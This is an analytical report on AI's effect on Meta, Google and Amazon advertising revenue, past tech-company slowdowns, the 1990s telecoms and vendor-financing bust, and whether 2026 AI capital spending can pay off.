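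Meta's own tests come closer to that. In 2025 it reported that a new model for choosing ads had raised conversions (sales or other results that advertisers want) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed. If Meta found a 4% gain every quarter and each one lasted, conversions would rise 17% in a year (1.04⁴ ≈ 1.17), which is more than the 14% rise in price. The reported gains are therefore large enough to matter, but Meta chooses which tests to publish, gains can fade, and advertisers may keep some of the benefit by paying less per sale.

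Other tests look at automated ad production. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Meta researchers compared two AI writing tools in a ten-week randomised test with nearly 35,000 advertisers. The newer tool, which they had trained on past click rates, raised clicks per impression by 6.7%. Outside the company, Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), in *The power of generative marketing*, ran a field test in which an AI-made banner won up to 50% more clicks than a human-made one. (The details of these studies and of Meta's 2025 test are provisional.)

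The 50% figure is the gain in clicks for one banner, not a typical gain or a gain in sales. *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2025) describes another problem with comparing ads on a live platform. The platform's targeting shows each ad to the people predicted to respond to it, so two ads can reach different audiences, and the winning ad may have won only because its audience was more responsive.

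Only one of the company figures covers advertisers' spending. EconoTimes reports that advertisers that followed the recommendations of Meta's AI business assistant got nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and raised their ad spending by 9%, compared with similar businesses that did not. Spending is the right thing to measure, but this was apparently not a randomised experiment, and a shop that is already growing may be more likely both to try a new tool and to raise its budget.

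Matching businesses by size or past spending may not solve this. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomised Facebook ad experiments by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. The estimates were often far too high (provisional). A convincing test would randomly withhold the assistant from some advertisers for several months and compare advertisers' total budgets, including spending on Google and TikTok.

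### Meta and its rivals in 2026

Meta has been growing much faster than the advertising market. WPP Media, a large buyer of ads, estimated that worldwide advertising revenue rose 8.8% in 2025, to $1.14 trillion, and forecast growth of 7.1% for 2026. Meta's advertising grew 22% in 2025. Its extra $35.5 billion was nearly 40% of the extra money spent on advertising anywhere. (All of these figures are provisional.)

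The gap between Meta and its main rivals widened in Q3 2026.

| Revenue growth | Meta | Google Search | Amazon advertising | Meta, two-year rate | Google Search, two-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 24% | 17% | 22% | 22% | 15% |
| Q1 2026 | 33% | 19% | 22% | 24% | 14% |
| Q2 2026 | 28% | 17% | 26% | 25% | 14% |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 12% | 12% | 26% | 13% |

*Meta's figures are for total revenue and Amazon's are in constant currency. The two-year rates are compound annual rates and are provisional.*

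The Google Search rates for the first two quarters are from Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*, and Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*. The Amazon rates are from Rijo (2026), *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*.

Google's year-over-year Search growth fell seven points between Q1 and Q3 2026, but the Q3 figure was measured against a much stronger quarter. Search had grown 10% in Q1 2025 and about 15% in Q3 2025 (both provisional). Its annualized growth over two years slowed by only about one point between Q1 and Q3 2026. Meta's year-over-year growth also seems to have slowed since Q1, but its two-year rate kept rising.

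Amazon attributes its slowdown mainly to Prime Day's earlier date. Growth for the second and third quarters combined was 18% (39.45 ÷ 33.39), which is still slower than the earlier 22% and consistent with the "high teens" that Amazon expects for Q4.

The totals do not support the simplest explanation for slower growth at two large sellers, a weaker advertising market. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had advertising revenue of $164.7 billion in Q3 2026, up 16% from $142.0 billion. If Amazon had grown 18% instead of 11%, the combined increase would have been about 17%, compared with a provisional 18% a year earlier. Prices were not weakening either. Meta's rose faster than before, and Rijo reports that Google's average price per click rose 4% in Q3, the same as over the first nine months of the year.

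Meta's share of the three companies' revenue rose from 35% to 38%, and it supplied 57% of their combined increase ($13.0 billion of $22.7 billion). Google's search revenue was still rising, so Meta's gain does not mean that advertisers were taking money away from Google. If many had left Google, the remaining bidders should have faced less competition and paid less per click.

Google's slowdown instead came entirely from clicks, which rose 8% in Q3, against 11% over the first nine months. Prices rose 4% in both periods, which implies revenue growth of 12.3% for the quarter and 15.4% for the nine months. The steady price growth is evidence against a mass departure of advertisers, but not proof, because fewer ad spaces and fewer bidders could have offsetting effects on price.

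AI answers are the most likely reason for the slowdown in clicks. Google's AI Mode answers questions in a conversation instead of with a page of links. Abu-Fadel reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts that AI Mode's lower earnings had contributed to the slowdown, but adds that they were not necessarily the only cause. I give Schindler's statement more weight than the usual claims on earnings calls because an executive has little reason to invent bad news about a product the company is promoting.

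Pichai reported that query growth was at a five-year high, so people do not yet seem to be leaving Google for ChatGPT and similar services, as investors fear. Google has not published the growth rate, which would be inflated if one conversation counts as several queries. But query growth sped up while click growth slowed, so the immediate problem seems to be fewer ad clicks per query.

Search revenue can grow more slowly than the number of queries if a rising share of queries use AI Mode and those queries earn less. In an invented example, an ordinary query earns 5 cents and an AI Mode query earns 2 cents. At first, 10 of 100 queries use AI Mode, and revenue is $4.70. A year later, 23 of 115 queries use AI Mode, and revenue is $5.06. Queries have grown 15%, but revenue has grown only about 8%.

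The loss looks small so far. If Google Search had kept its two-year growth rate of 14.3% a year, revenue in Q3 2026 would have been $64.5 billion instead of $63.35 billion, a shortfall of about $1.2 billion, or 2%. Year-over-year growth would have been 14%, still well below the 19% of Q1, so most of the slowdown in reported growth came from comparison with stronger year-earlier quarters.

Google may recover some of the money. It is extending ads in AI Mode to more countries and testing ads in the United States that appear during longer conversations. AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary searches, so Google learns more about what a person wants to buy. Meta has an easier task because its AI mostly chooses which posts and ads to put in a feed that already has room for ads, while Google has to fit them into a new kind of page.

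## Earlier slowdowns and spending booms compared

The large technology companies recovered from every slowdown between 2001 and 2019, but their growth rates were rarely still rising three years after the low point. In the current recovery, they were still rising at four of the five companies. This growth could end, however. Equipment makers' sales also rose for years in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, until their customers ran out of money.

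### Four earlier slowdowns

The cases are the slump of 2001 to 2003, after internet and telecoms shares collapsed; the recession of 2008 to 2010; the strong dollar of 2015 and 2016; and the slower growth of 2018 and 2019. The list leaves out some slowdowns, such as Apple's 2013 financial year, when the first iPhone boom faded and growth fell from 45% to 9% (provisional).

Of the five companies, only Amazon, Apple and Microsoft matter for the first case. Their combined revenue in 2000 was about $34 billion, a sixtieth of what all five had in 2025. Google was then a small private company, and Facebook did not exist. By 2008 Google was large, but Facebook's revenue was still below $1 billion. All five were large by 2015.

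In the table, the low point is each company's year of slowest growth during the slowdown, and the earlier rate is its growth the year before. For the 2022–23 plateau, the earlier rate is from 2019 instead, because the pandemic inflated growth in 2021.

| Slowdown and company | Revenue in the earlier year ($ billion) | Earlier rate | Low point | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
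|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2001–03** | | | | | | |
| Amazon | 2.8 | 68 | 13 | 26 | 34 | 31 |
| Apple | 8.0* | 30* | −33* | 7* | 8* | 33 |
| Microsoft | 23.0 | 16 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14* |
| **2008–10** | | | | | | |
| Alphabet (then Google) | 21.8 | 31 | 9 | 24 | 29 | 21 |
| Amazon | 19.2 | 29 | 28 | 40 | 41 | 27 |
| Apple | 37.5 | 53 | 14 | 52 | 66 | 45 |
| Microsoft | 60.4 | 18 | −3 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
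| **2015–16** | | | | | | |
| Alphabet | 66.0 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| Apple | 233.7 | 28 | −8 | 6 | 16 | −2 |
| Meta | 12.5 | 58 | 44 | 54 | 47 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 93.6 | 8 | −9 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| **2018–19** | | | | | | |
| Alphabet | 136.8 | 23 | 18 | 13 | 41 | 10 |
| Amazon | 232.9 | 31 | 20 | 38 | 22 | 9 |
| Apple | 265.6 | 16 | −2 | 6 | 33 | 8 |
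| Meta | 55.8 | 37 | 27 | 22 | 37 | −1 |
| Microsoft | 110.4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| **2022–23** | | | | | | |
| Alphabet | 161.9 | 18 | 9 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Amazon | 280.5 | 20 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Apple | 267.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Meta | 70.7 | 27 | −1 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 134.2 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 |

*Growth in per cent. Apple and Microsoft are in their own financial years before 2022–23. Google's 21% leaves out Motorola, which it bought in 2012. The last figures for Alphabet and Apple in 2022–23 are for the year to September 2026. An asterisk marks a provisional figure, and all figures for the three middle slowdowns and the earlier rates for 2022–23 are provisional too.*

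Most of the 2001–03 figures come from the companies. Microsoft's *Selected Financial Data* covers its financial years 1999 to 2003, and Amazon gave its 1999 and 2000 sales in a shareholder letter. Apple's 33% growth is calculated from revenue of $6.21 billion and $8.28 billion, as reported by Network Computing.

In a lasting acceleration, unlike a rebound, growth should exceed its earlier rate at some point in the three years and be higher in the third year than in the second.

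| Slowdown | Companies | Passed the earlier rate | Still rising in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–03 | 3 | Apple | Apple, Microsoft |
| 2008–10 | 4 | Amazon, Apple | None |
| 2015–16 | 5 | Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft | None |
| 2018–19 | 5 | All except Meta | None |
| 2022–23 | 5 | Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft | All except Meta |

The 2018–19 case is nearly useless for comparison because the pandemic began a year later and obscured any recovery under way. In the other three past cases, growth exceeded its earlier rate in six of 12 recoveries but was still rising in the third year in only two.

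Exceeding the earlier growth rate is the weaker test. Three of those six cases followed the 2015–16 slowdown, much of which came from exchange rates. Alphabet's revenue, for example, grew 14% in 2015 as reported but 20% in constant currency (provisional), so its growth had hardly slowed.

It is rarer for growth to still be rising in the third year of a recovery, but a slow start makes it easier. The five companies' combined revenue grew about 7% in 2016, then 19%, 20% and 14% in the next three years (the rates for 2016 to 2018 are provisional). That recovery was nearly complete after one year and had faded by the third, whereas growth after 2022 rose gradually every year and took three years to return to the 2019 rate.

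The two companies that were still rising after 2001 then diverged. Microsoft's growth fell to 8% the next year (provisional), while Apple's rose to 68%, on sales of $13.9 billion (Apple).

Apple's two strongest recoveries came from new products. The iPod accounted for about 57% of the company's revenue increase in its 2005 financial year, and the iPhone and iPad accounted for 87% in 2011 (both figures are provisional). A rebound in sales of existing computers would not have produced growth like that.

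Cloud computing is the nearest equivalent in 2026. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud are all growing faster than in early 2022, before their slump, and growth at all three was still rising about three years after its low. Neither is true of Google Search or Amazon's businesses outside AWS. Apple is harder to classify because its growth easily passed the 2019 rate but slowed to 12% in Q3 2026. Meta's growth over the year to September 2026 was only about one percentage point above its 2019 rate.

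### Forecasts of internet traffic

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to new competitors, and both new and established carriers began to build. Capex at publicly traded telecoms service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004). By 2002 it had fallen to $49 billion.

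Much of the building rested on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, traced the claim to a brief period in 1995 and 1996 when it was true. Traffic then went back to doubling about once a year, but people kept repeating the claim. A US Commerce Department paper repeated a version of it in April 1998, according to a message Odlyzko posted in 2010. In late 2000 the chief executive of Level 3, a fibre company, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that supply could not catch up with demand for years.

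Simple arithmetic refutes the claim that internet traffic doubled every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that 500 million users would each have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that could carry 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

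A second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) gives each kind of traffic's share and growth rate at the end of 1997. Extending those rates over four years shows how far off the forecasts were.

| Use of US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size after four years |
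|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private business lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **399** |

The result is a fourfold increase, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of how much demand actually grew. If the internet's share had grown 16-fold a year, total demand would have risen more than 6,500-fold.

Capacity rose about 500-fold over the same four years. A carrier that believed the forecast would have expected a severe shortage while it was helping to build a glut. Most of the increase came from better equipment, which sent about 100 times as much data down each fibre, while new fibre accounted for only a fivefold increase.

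Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, failed even though its forecast that traffic would double each year was about right. It had also assumed that rivals would struggle to get the cable, ships and permits they needed. Rivals did get them, partly because they believed exaggerated traffic forecasts, and prices collapsed. Expanding into land networks made Global Crossing's position worse.

### Loans from suppliers

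Carriers borrowed most of the money for this spending. Quartz (2026) reports that they issued more than $500 billion of bonds in the United States between 1996 and 2001. Equipment makers also lent them money, a practice known as **vendor financing**.

Suppose a supplier lends a new phone company $100 to buy a switch that cost the supplier $60 to make. The supplier records a $100 sale and a $40 profit, but it has spent $60 and received no cash. If the phone company fails and the supplier recovers $14, the profit turns into a loss of $46.

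The 14% recovery in the example is close to that in a real case. Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, extended $150 million of credit to a carrier called NETtel in 2000. NETtel filed for bankruptcy that October, and by December the highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*.

Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, offered its customers the most financing. eWeek puts its credit commitments to customers at $5.7 billion in 2000, while Treasury & Risk (2002) puts its vendor financing at more than $8 billion at its height, about a fifth of Lucent's peak annual sales. The two figures may use different dates or definitions. Nortel's commitments were $4.1 billion at the end of 2000, and Cisco, which made internet routers, had $2 billion available to lend.

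In April 2001 the carrier Winstar missed about $75 million of interest payments, filed for bankruptcy and sued Lucent for $10 billion over a supply agreement (Gregson 2001, *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing*). Lucent was itself short of cash by then. In February it had held tense talks with its banks over new credit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*.

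Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in fiscal 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its workforce fell from 153,000 to 29,800 (Lazonick and March, in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*). Spin-offs account for part of that fall, but the company had not regained its old position when it merged with Alcatel.

### Cisco before and after the fall

Cisco had lent less than Lucent and had plenty of cash, so it is a better guide to what happens to a financially sound supplier when its customers stop building.

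| Financial year to July | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales ($ billion) | 18.9 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 22.0 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| Growth | 56%* | 18% | −15% | 0% | 17% | 13% | 15% |

*An asterisk marks a provisional figure.*

Cisco's sales did not pass their 2001 peak until 2005, and growth never again came close to its 2000 rate. The sales figures up to 2004 are from Cisco's *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders*, and the later ones are from Cisco (2006).

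Cisco's sales grew 18% in its 2001 financial year, even though they fell about 30% between the January and April quarters (provisional). The company had kept buying parts for orders that disappeared, and it took a $2.2 billion charge for excess inventory. Revenue growth was a poor warning sign of the downturn because it stayed high until customers cut their orders.

Doms offers a way to judge how much of the wider boom was justified. A Federal Reserve model predicted how much American businesses should invest in information technology, mainly from how fast the technology's price was falling. From 1994 to 1998 the model predicted growth of 24.4% a year, and investment grew 25.2%. In 1999 it predicted 14.7%, and investment grew 20.5%. In 2001 it predicted a 7.9% rise, and investment fell 7.8%. By this measure, most of the boom was justified, and the excess came in its last two years. Doms estimates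 that telecoms companies accounted for most of the increase in 2000 and more than two-thirds of the fall in 2001.

Microsoft's sales still grew 10% to 13% a year during this period, but it wrote off $4.8 billion of investments in its 2001 financial year, mainly cable and telecoms holdings, and another $4.3 billion in 2002. The write-offs equalled 39% of its operating profit for the two years ($9.12 billion of $23.63 billion). The cloud companies' stakes in AI developers expose them to the same kind of loss, on top of any lost sales.

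The network outlasted the companies that built it. Much of the fibre from around 2000 apparently never carried traffic, because better fibre came on the market. But carriers had often buried several empty ducts beside the one they used, and some later ran newer fibre through them, so the routes seem to have had as much lasting value as the original fibre.

### Likenesses and differences

| | Telecoms, 1996 to 2001 | AI, to 2026 |
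|---|---|---|
| Rise in capex | 2.6-fold in five years | About 4.9-fold in three years, at the four biggest spenders |
| Who borrows | The carriers, for most of their building | The four paid mostly from their own cash at first, but now need more outside money |
| Suppliers' support for customers | Loans to buy equipment | Mainly shares in AI developers that buy computing |
| How full the capacity is | Capacity grew 500-fold and demand fourfold | Cloud companies report shortages, and their margins have risen |
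| How fast it ages | Ducts last for decades, electronics much less | Servers last five or six years in the accounts, buildings far longer |
| How customers earn money | Many new carriers sold similar services to too few subscribers | Developers' sales are growing fast but remain far below their commitments |

In this comparison, Nvidia corresponds to Cisco and Lucent, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft correspond to the carriers. But the cloud companies also supply AI developers, so they could lose money both on idle data centres and on customers who cannot pay.

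The best reason to expect a milder ending is that the large technology companies depend less on borrowing. A carrier with heavy debts and no profit fails when lenders lose confidence, whereas Microsoft can just build less. That advantage is shrinking, because the four companies' capex rose from 25% of their revenue in 2025 to 43% in Q3 2026 (210 ÷ 486.4), and both Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow.

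The evidence on capacity also favours AI, provided it comes from use rather than forecasts. In 2000 Level 3 talked of endless shortage, much as cloud executives do now, but the margins of AWS and Google Cloud suggest that they are filling their new capacity. Technical progress could still quickly turn today's shortage into a surplus, even if no more data centres were built. This would happen if better chips or software could do the same work with a tenth of the computing and customers did not respond by using more.

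If servers last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fleet loses a fifth of its capacity each year that nobody replaces them, so a surplus would clear much faster than the fibre glut did. But less of the investment would remain useful afterwards, because most of the money has gone on servers rather than on buildings and power connections, which would last as the fibre ducts did.

If AI capex fell by 60%, as telecoms capex did, the four companies' spending would drop from about $730 billion to about $295 billion. That would still be twice what they spent in 2023.

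### What recent studies conclude

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, reject a single verdict on AI. They argue that some parts of the industry, such as highly valued private AI developers and speculative data centre projects, show signs of a bubble, while the largest suppliers have real revenue and high margins. Their test for a cloud company is whether a year's AI revenue covers three costs:

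AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Harbour, the invented company with one new server, just passes. With a six-year server life and a 10% cost of capital, it needs $10,000 + $4,000 + $6,000 = $20,000 a year, which is exactly what its customer pays. If the server lasts only three years, Harbour needs $30,000 a year and fails. Whether the spending pays off therefore depends on how long AI chips last, which is disputed.

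Others more firmly reject the view that the AI boom is a bubble like the dot-com one. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (2025) compared research publishing and investor behaviour in the dot-com and AI eras. It concluded that either no AI bubble would form in the near future or one was forming with a different structure. This conclusion is hard to disprove, and the study concedes that the growth in AI papers may have hidden the usual patterns. Quartz also finds that AI borrowing is not a repeat of the telecoms debt story, though it calls the longer answer "more unsettling".

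*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) uses the telecoms case to argue that a technology can change the world and still be the subject of a bubble. It finds that the history does not show that a crash is inevitable, or that everything built will stay useful after one.

A sharp cut in AI spending could weaken the economy in which the five companies sell advertising, phones and software. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that private investment in the United States grew at annual rates of 7.1%, 4.4% and 1.0% in the first three quarters of 2025. Technology spending contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points of that growth, so all other private investment combined was shrinking.

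### The trouble with a handful of cases

The table of recoveries includes only companies that did well. Someone choosing five large technology companies in 2000 might well have picked Cisco and Lucent and left out Amazon. Cisco fails both tests, because its best growth rate in the three years after the low point was 17%, below its starting rate of 18% in 2001, and its growth was slowing by the third year. Including Lucent would have made the record look even worse.

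The 12 recoveries also amount to only three separate episodes, because companies in the same recession face the same customers and exchange rates. Several of the most striking numbers come from Apple. Growth rates are also hard to compare because the companies were much smaller then. Amazon's 68% growth in 2000 took $1.1 billion of extra sales, an amount the five companies now collect in about four hours.

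Using telecoms as the example of a spending boom introduces its own bias, because people remember that boom for its crash. Wang and Chen also list cloud computing among past technology booms, where the leading companies' heavy building produced lasting profits. They cite Greenwood and colleagues (2019), who found that sharp rises in an industry's share prices made a crash more likely but did not predict low returns on average. The second finding depends on including the rises that did not end in a crash.

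## How long the growth could last

Fast growth could well last through 2027, because the cloud companies still have more orders than capacity. After that, it would depend on AI revenue multiplying again and on investors paying for data centres that the companies can no longer fund from their own cash. Few companies this large have grown so fast for five years, and almost none have done so for ten.

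### How often large companies keep growing fast

A **base rate** is how often something has happened in similar cases. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016) gives base rates for the sales of the world's 1,000 most valuable companies in each year from 1950 to 2015. The table shows only the companies with sales above $50 billion in 2015 dollars.

| Yearly sales growth, after inflation | Share that managed it for five years | Share that managed it for ten years |
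|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| More than 15% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| More than 20% | 0.9% | None |

*Based on 1,810 five-year cases and 1,099 ten-year cases. One company can supply many cases, each with a different starting year.*

The five companies' combined revenue grew 16.9% in the year to Q3 2026, or about 14% after an assumed 3% inflation. Few large companies have sustained growth close to that rate for five years. Growth in one year also only weakly predicts growth in the next, with a correlation of 0.30 across the whole sample.

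A record of fast growth makes further fast growth slightly more likely. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, counted how many American companies beat the median growth rate for several years in a row. Their sample covers 1951 to 1998 and averages about 2,900 companies a year.

| Beat the median every year | All companies | Large companies | Technology companies | Expected by chance |
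|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, five years | 6.3% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Sales, ten years | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Profit, five years | 3.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Profit, ten years | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

*Growth is per share, with dividends reinvested. Profit excludes one-off items.*

Five-year runs of fast sales growth were rare, but about twice as common as chance would produce. Runs of profit growth were hardly more common than chance would produce. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company can keep sales rising by cutting prices or entering new markets, but that this lowers its profit margins.

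None of these samples contains many companies as large as today's. *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) looks separately at American companies with sales above $100 billion. In 367 cases between 1984 and 2020, these companies grew an average of 2.1% a year over five years, before adjusting for inflation. Only 49 of those cases were technology companies, and they grew 0.9% a year. Amazon's revenue in 2025 was $717 billion, seven times the $100 billion threshold, and Alphabet's is now running at half a trillion dollars a year.

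Amazon has already beaten the base rates once. In 2017 an analyst forecast that its sales would grow 16% a year from 2016 to 2025, and Mauboussin's data showed that no company with sales above $100 billion had grown that fast for that long. Amazon's sales grew 20% a year, from $136 billion to $717 billion. Mauboussin and Callahan argue that software and other intangible assets, which cost little to copy, let the most successful companies grow faster than they could when growth depended on factories and shops. That argument applies less well to the current boom, because a cloud company has to buy more servers to serve more AI customers.

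### Amazon's forecast for AWS

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, from an annual rate of $184 billion, and to reach $1 trillion a year in five to ten years. No business has ever had annual revenue of $1 trillion, according to *Andy Jassy’s prediction* (Bishop, 2026).

| | Revenue ($ billion) | Increase over the year ($ billion) |
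|---|---|---|
| Rate in Q3 2026 | 184 | 52 |
| One year later, at 40% growth | 258 | 74 |
| Two years later, at 40% growth | 361 | 103 |

*The Q3 2026 rate is the quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Revenue for calendar 2026 will be somewhat lower, because the earlier quarters were smaller.*

AWS would therefore have to add twice as much revenue in the second year as it did in the year to Q3 2026, when the three big clouds added about $0.30 of annual revenue for each dollar of capex. At the same ratio, AWS would need capex of about $245 billion in the first year (74 ÷ 0.30) and $343 billion in the second. It spent $51 billion in Q3 2026, an annual rate of about $204 billion.

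The trillion-dollar forecast implies very different growth rates depending on the timeline. To reach $1 trillion in five years, AWS would have to grow 40% a year. To reach it in ten, it would have to grow 18% a year, or only 14% a year after 2028 if it meets its targets for the first two years.

Growth of 40% is about 36% after inflation. Nine of the 2,152 three-year cases in Mauboussin's class of companies above $50 billion grew by more than 35% a year, and none of the 1,810 five-year cases did. Most of the fastest-growing companies got there by buying others, according to Morgan Stanley, so the record is even less encouraging for a business that grows by selling more. These cases are an imperfect match for AWS, which is a division rather than a company and can draw on cash from the rest of Amazon.

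The 40% forecast for 2027 is nevertheless plausible. AWS's growth had already risen from 28% in Q1 2026 to 37% in Q2 and 39% in Q3. In July, Jassy said AWS would be short of capacity in 2026 and 2027, and called existing demand for 2028 "striking" (Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

The bigger risk for 2027 is late construction. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) cites a database of 16,000 large projects of all kinds, only 8.5% of which finished on time and on budget. Data centres may do better than tunnels and opera houses, since companies increasingly build them from standard modules.

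### What the spending has to earn

Wang and Chen's test requires AI revenue to cover depreciation, running costs and a return on capital. The calculation below applies it to the $730 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026.

If the assets all last six years, depreciation is $122 billion a year (730 ÷ 6). A 10% return on $730 billion adds $73 billion, so the companies would need $195 billion in the first year to cover both, before running costs. The dollar return then shrinks each year as the companies write the assets down.

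A six-year life is too short for buildings and may be too long for chips. The table uses Alphabet's Q3 2026 split of 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centres.

| Assumed life | Depreciation | 10% return | Total before running costs | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything six years | 122 | 73 | 195 | 278 |
| Servers six years, buildings 20 | 92 | 73 | 165 | 236 |
| Servers four years, buildings 20 | 131 | 73 | 204 | 292 |
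| Servers three years, buildings 20 | 171 | 73 | 244 | 348 |

*Billions of dollars in the first full year. The last column assumes that electricity, staff and other running costs take 30% of revenue, so it is the total divided by 0.7.*

Halving the life of the servers raises the revenue needed by almost half. The life of the buildings matters much less, because buildings account for only about a third of the depreciation even when the servers last six years.

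The four companies' capex from earlier years, about $1,385 billion from 2024 to 2026, also has to pay off. If servers last six years and buildings last 20, that would require about $430 billion of revenue in 2027. This is the sum of $174 billion of depreciation and a $127 billion return on the part not yet written down, divided by 0.7.

*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's share of the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at about 75%. Applying that share to all three years lowers the requirement to about $320 billion.

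For comparison, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. AI revenue would therefore have to grow by at least 60% to cover the spending in 2027. It has been growing much faster than that, but the four companies would not collect all of it, because some goes to AI developers, other cloud companies and software firms. However, the estimate leaves out what Meta and Google earn from using AI to sell advertising.

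The revenue figure is the weakest part of the calculation. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* finds that four widely cited estimates of business AI revenue for 2025 differ by a factor of 40, largely because people do not agree on what to count. For example, a company that adds an AI assistant to an existing office subscription could count the whole subscription as AI revenue or only the price increase.

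Falling prices make the test harder to pass in later years. Harbour's new server only just passes in its first year, with $20,000 of rent. In the second year Harbour needs $19,000, because the server is worth less and so has to earn a smaller return. If rents fell 10% a year and Harbour had no fixed contract, it would collect only $18,000.

St. Amant and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, report that the price of a given level of AI performance is clearly falling, so costs have to fall at least as fast to protect returns. They also show that handling short and long requests on separate groups of machines cut the number of AI chips needed for an hour of Microsoft's real traffic by about half. Savings like this would let existing servers earn more if customers use the extra capacity.

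### Cash now, depreciation later

Cash is a more immediate limit on this growth than profit. Fitzgerald calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion in the year to Q3 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

Amazon's cash from operations rose from $115.9 billion in 2024 to $139.5 billion in 2025 (Amazon) and $161.4 billion in the year to June 2026 (Amazon), but its capital spending rose faster. So its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, and to minus $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

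Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in a share sale in June 2026, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. How long that money lasts depends on Alphabet's capital spending in 2027, which Gerut reports should reach about $300 billion. Alphabet has said only that this spending will "increase significantly".

| Alphabet in 2027, a rough calculation | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations at the Q3 2026 rate (42.3 × 4) | 169 |
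| The same, if it grows 25% | 211 |
| Capex | 300 |
| Shortfall | 89 |

The share sale would cover about one year of this shortfall. The estimate may overstate the shortfall, because a European fine and the purchase of parts for TPU systems reduced Alphabet's cash in Q3. Alphabet could also borrow.

Alphabet could also build less, but its contracts make that harder than before. At the end of Q3 2026 it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, covering equipment, capacity and energy over several years, and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet started (Fitzgerald). Together these come to about twice its annual revenue. The freedom to stop building is an advantage the large technology companies have over the telecoms carriers, and these commitments weaken it.

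Capital spending reduces profits much later than it reduces cash. The next table shows the estimated depreciation on the four companies' spending since 2024 if capex stayed at $730 billion a year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation ($ billion) | 82 | 174 | 266 | 358 | 450 |

*Assumes six-year servers, 20-year buildings and a full year of depreciation starting the year after purchase.*

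Depreciation would rise more than fivefold by 2030 even if spending stopped rising. At the four companies' Q3 2026 revenue rate of about $1,950 billion a year, 2026 depreciation equals 4% of revenue. By 2030 it would equal 13% if revenue grew 15% a year, or 17% if revenue grew 8% a year. Operating margins would therefore fall by nine to 13 percentage points unless other costs fell as a share of revenue. Today's strong margins are weak evidence that the spending will pay off, because the companies have not yet recorded most of its cost as an expense.

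### Forecasts to 2030

| Forecast | Who made it | Growth it implies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capex of $1.6 trillion in 2031, from $765 billion in 2026 | Goldman Sachs | 16% a year | The baseline of a model of AI supply |
| Capex of $1 trillion in 2027 at the four companies | Fitzgerald | 37% | Companies' hints about 2027 |
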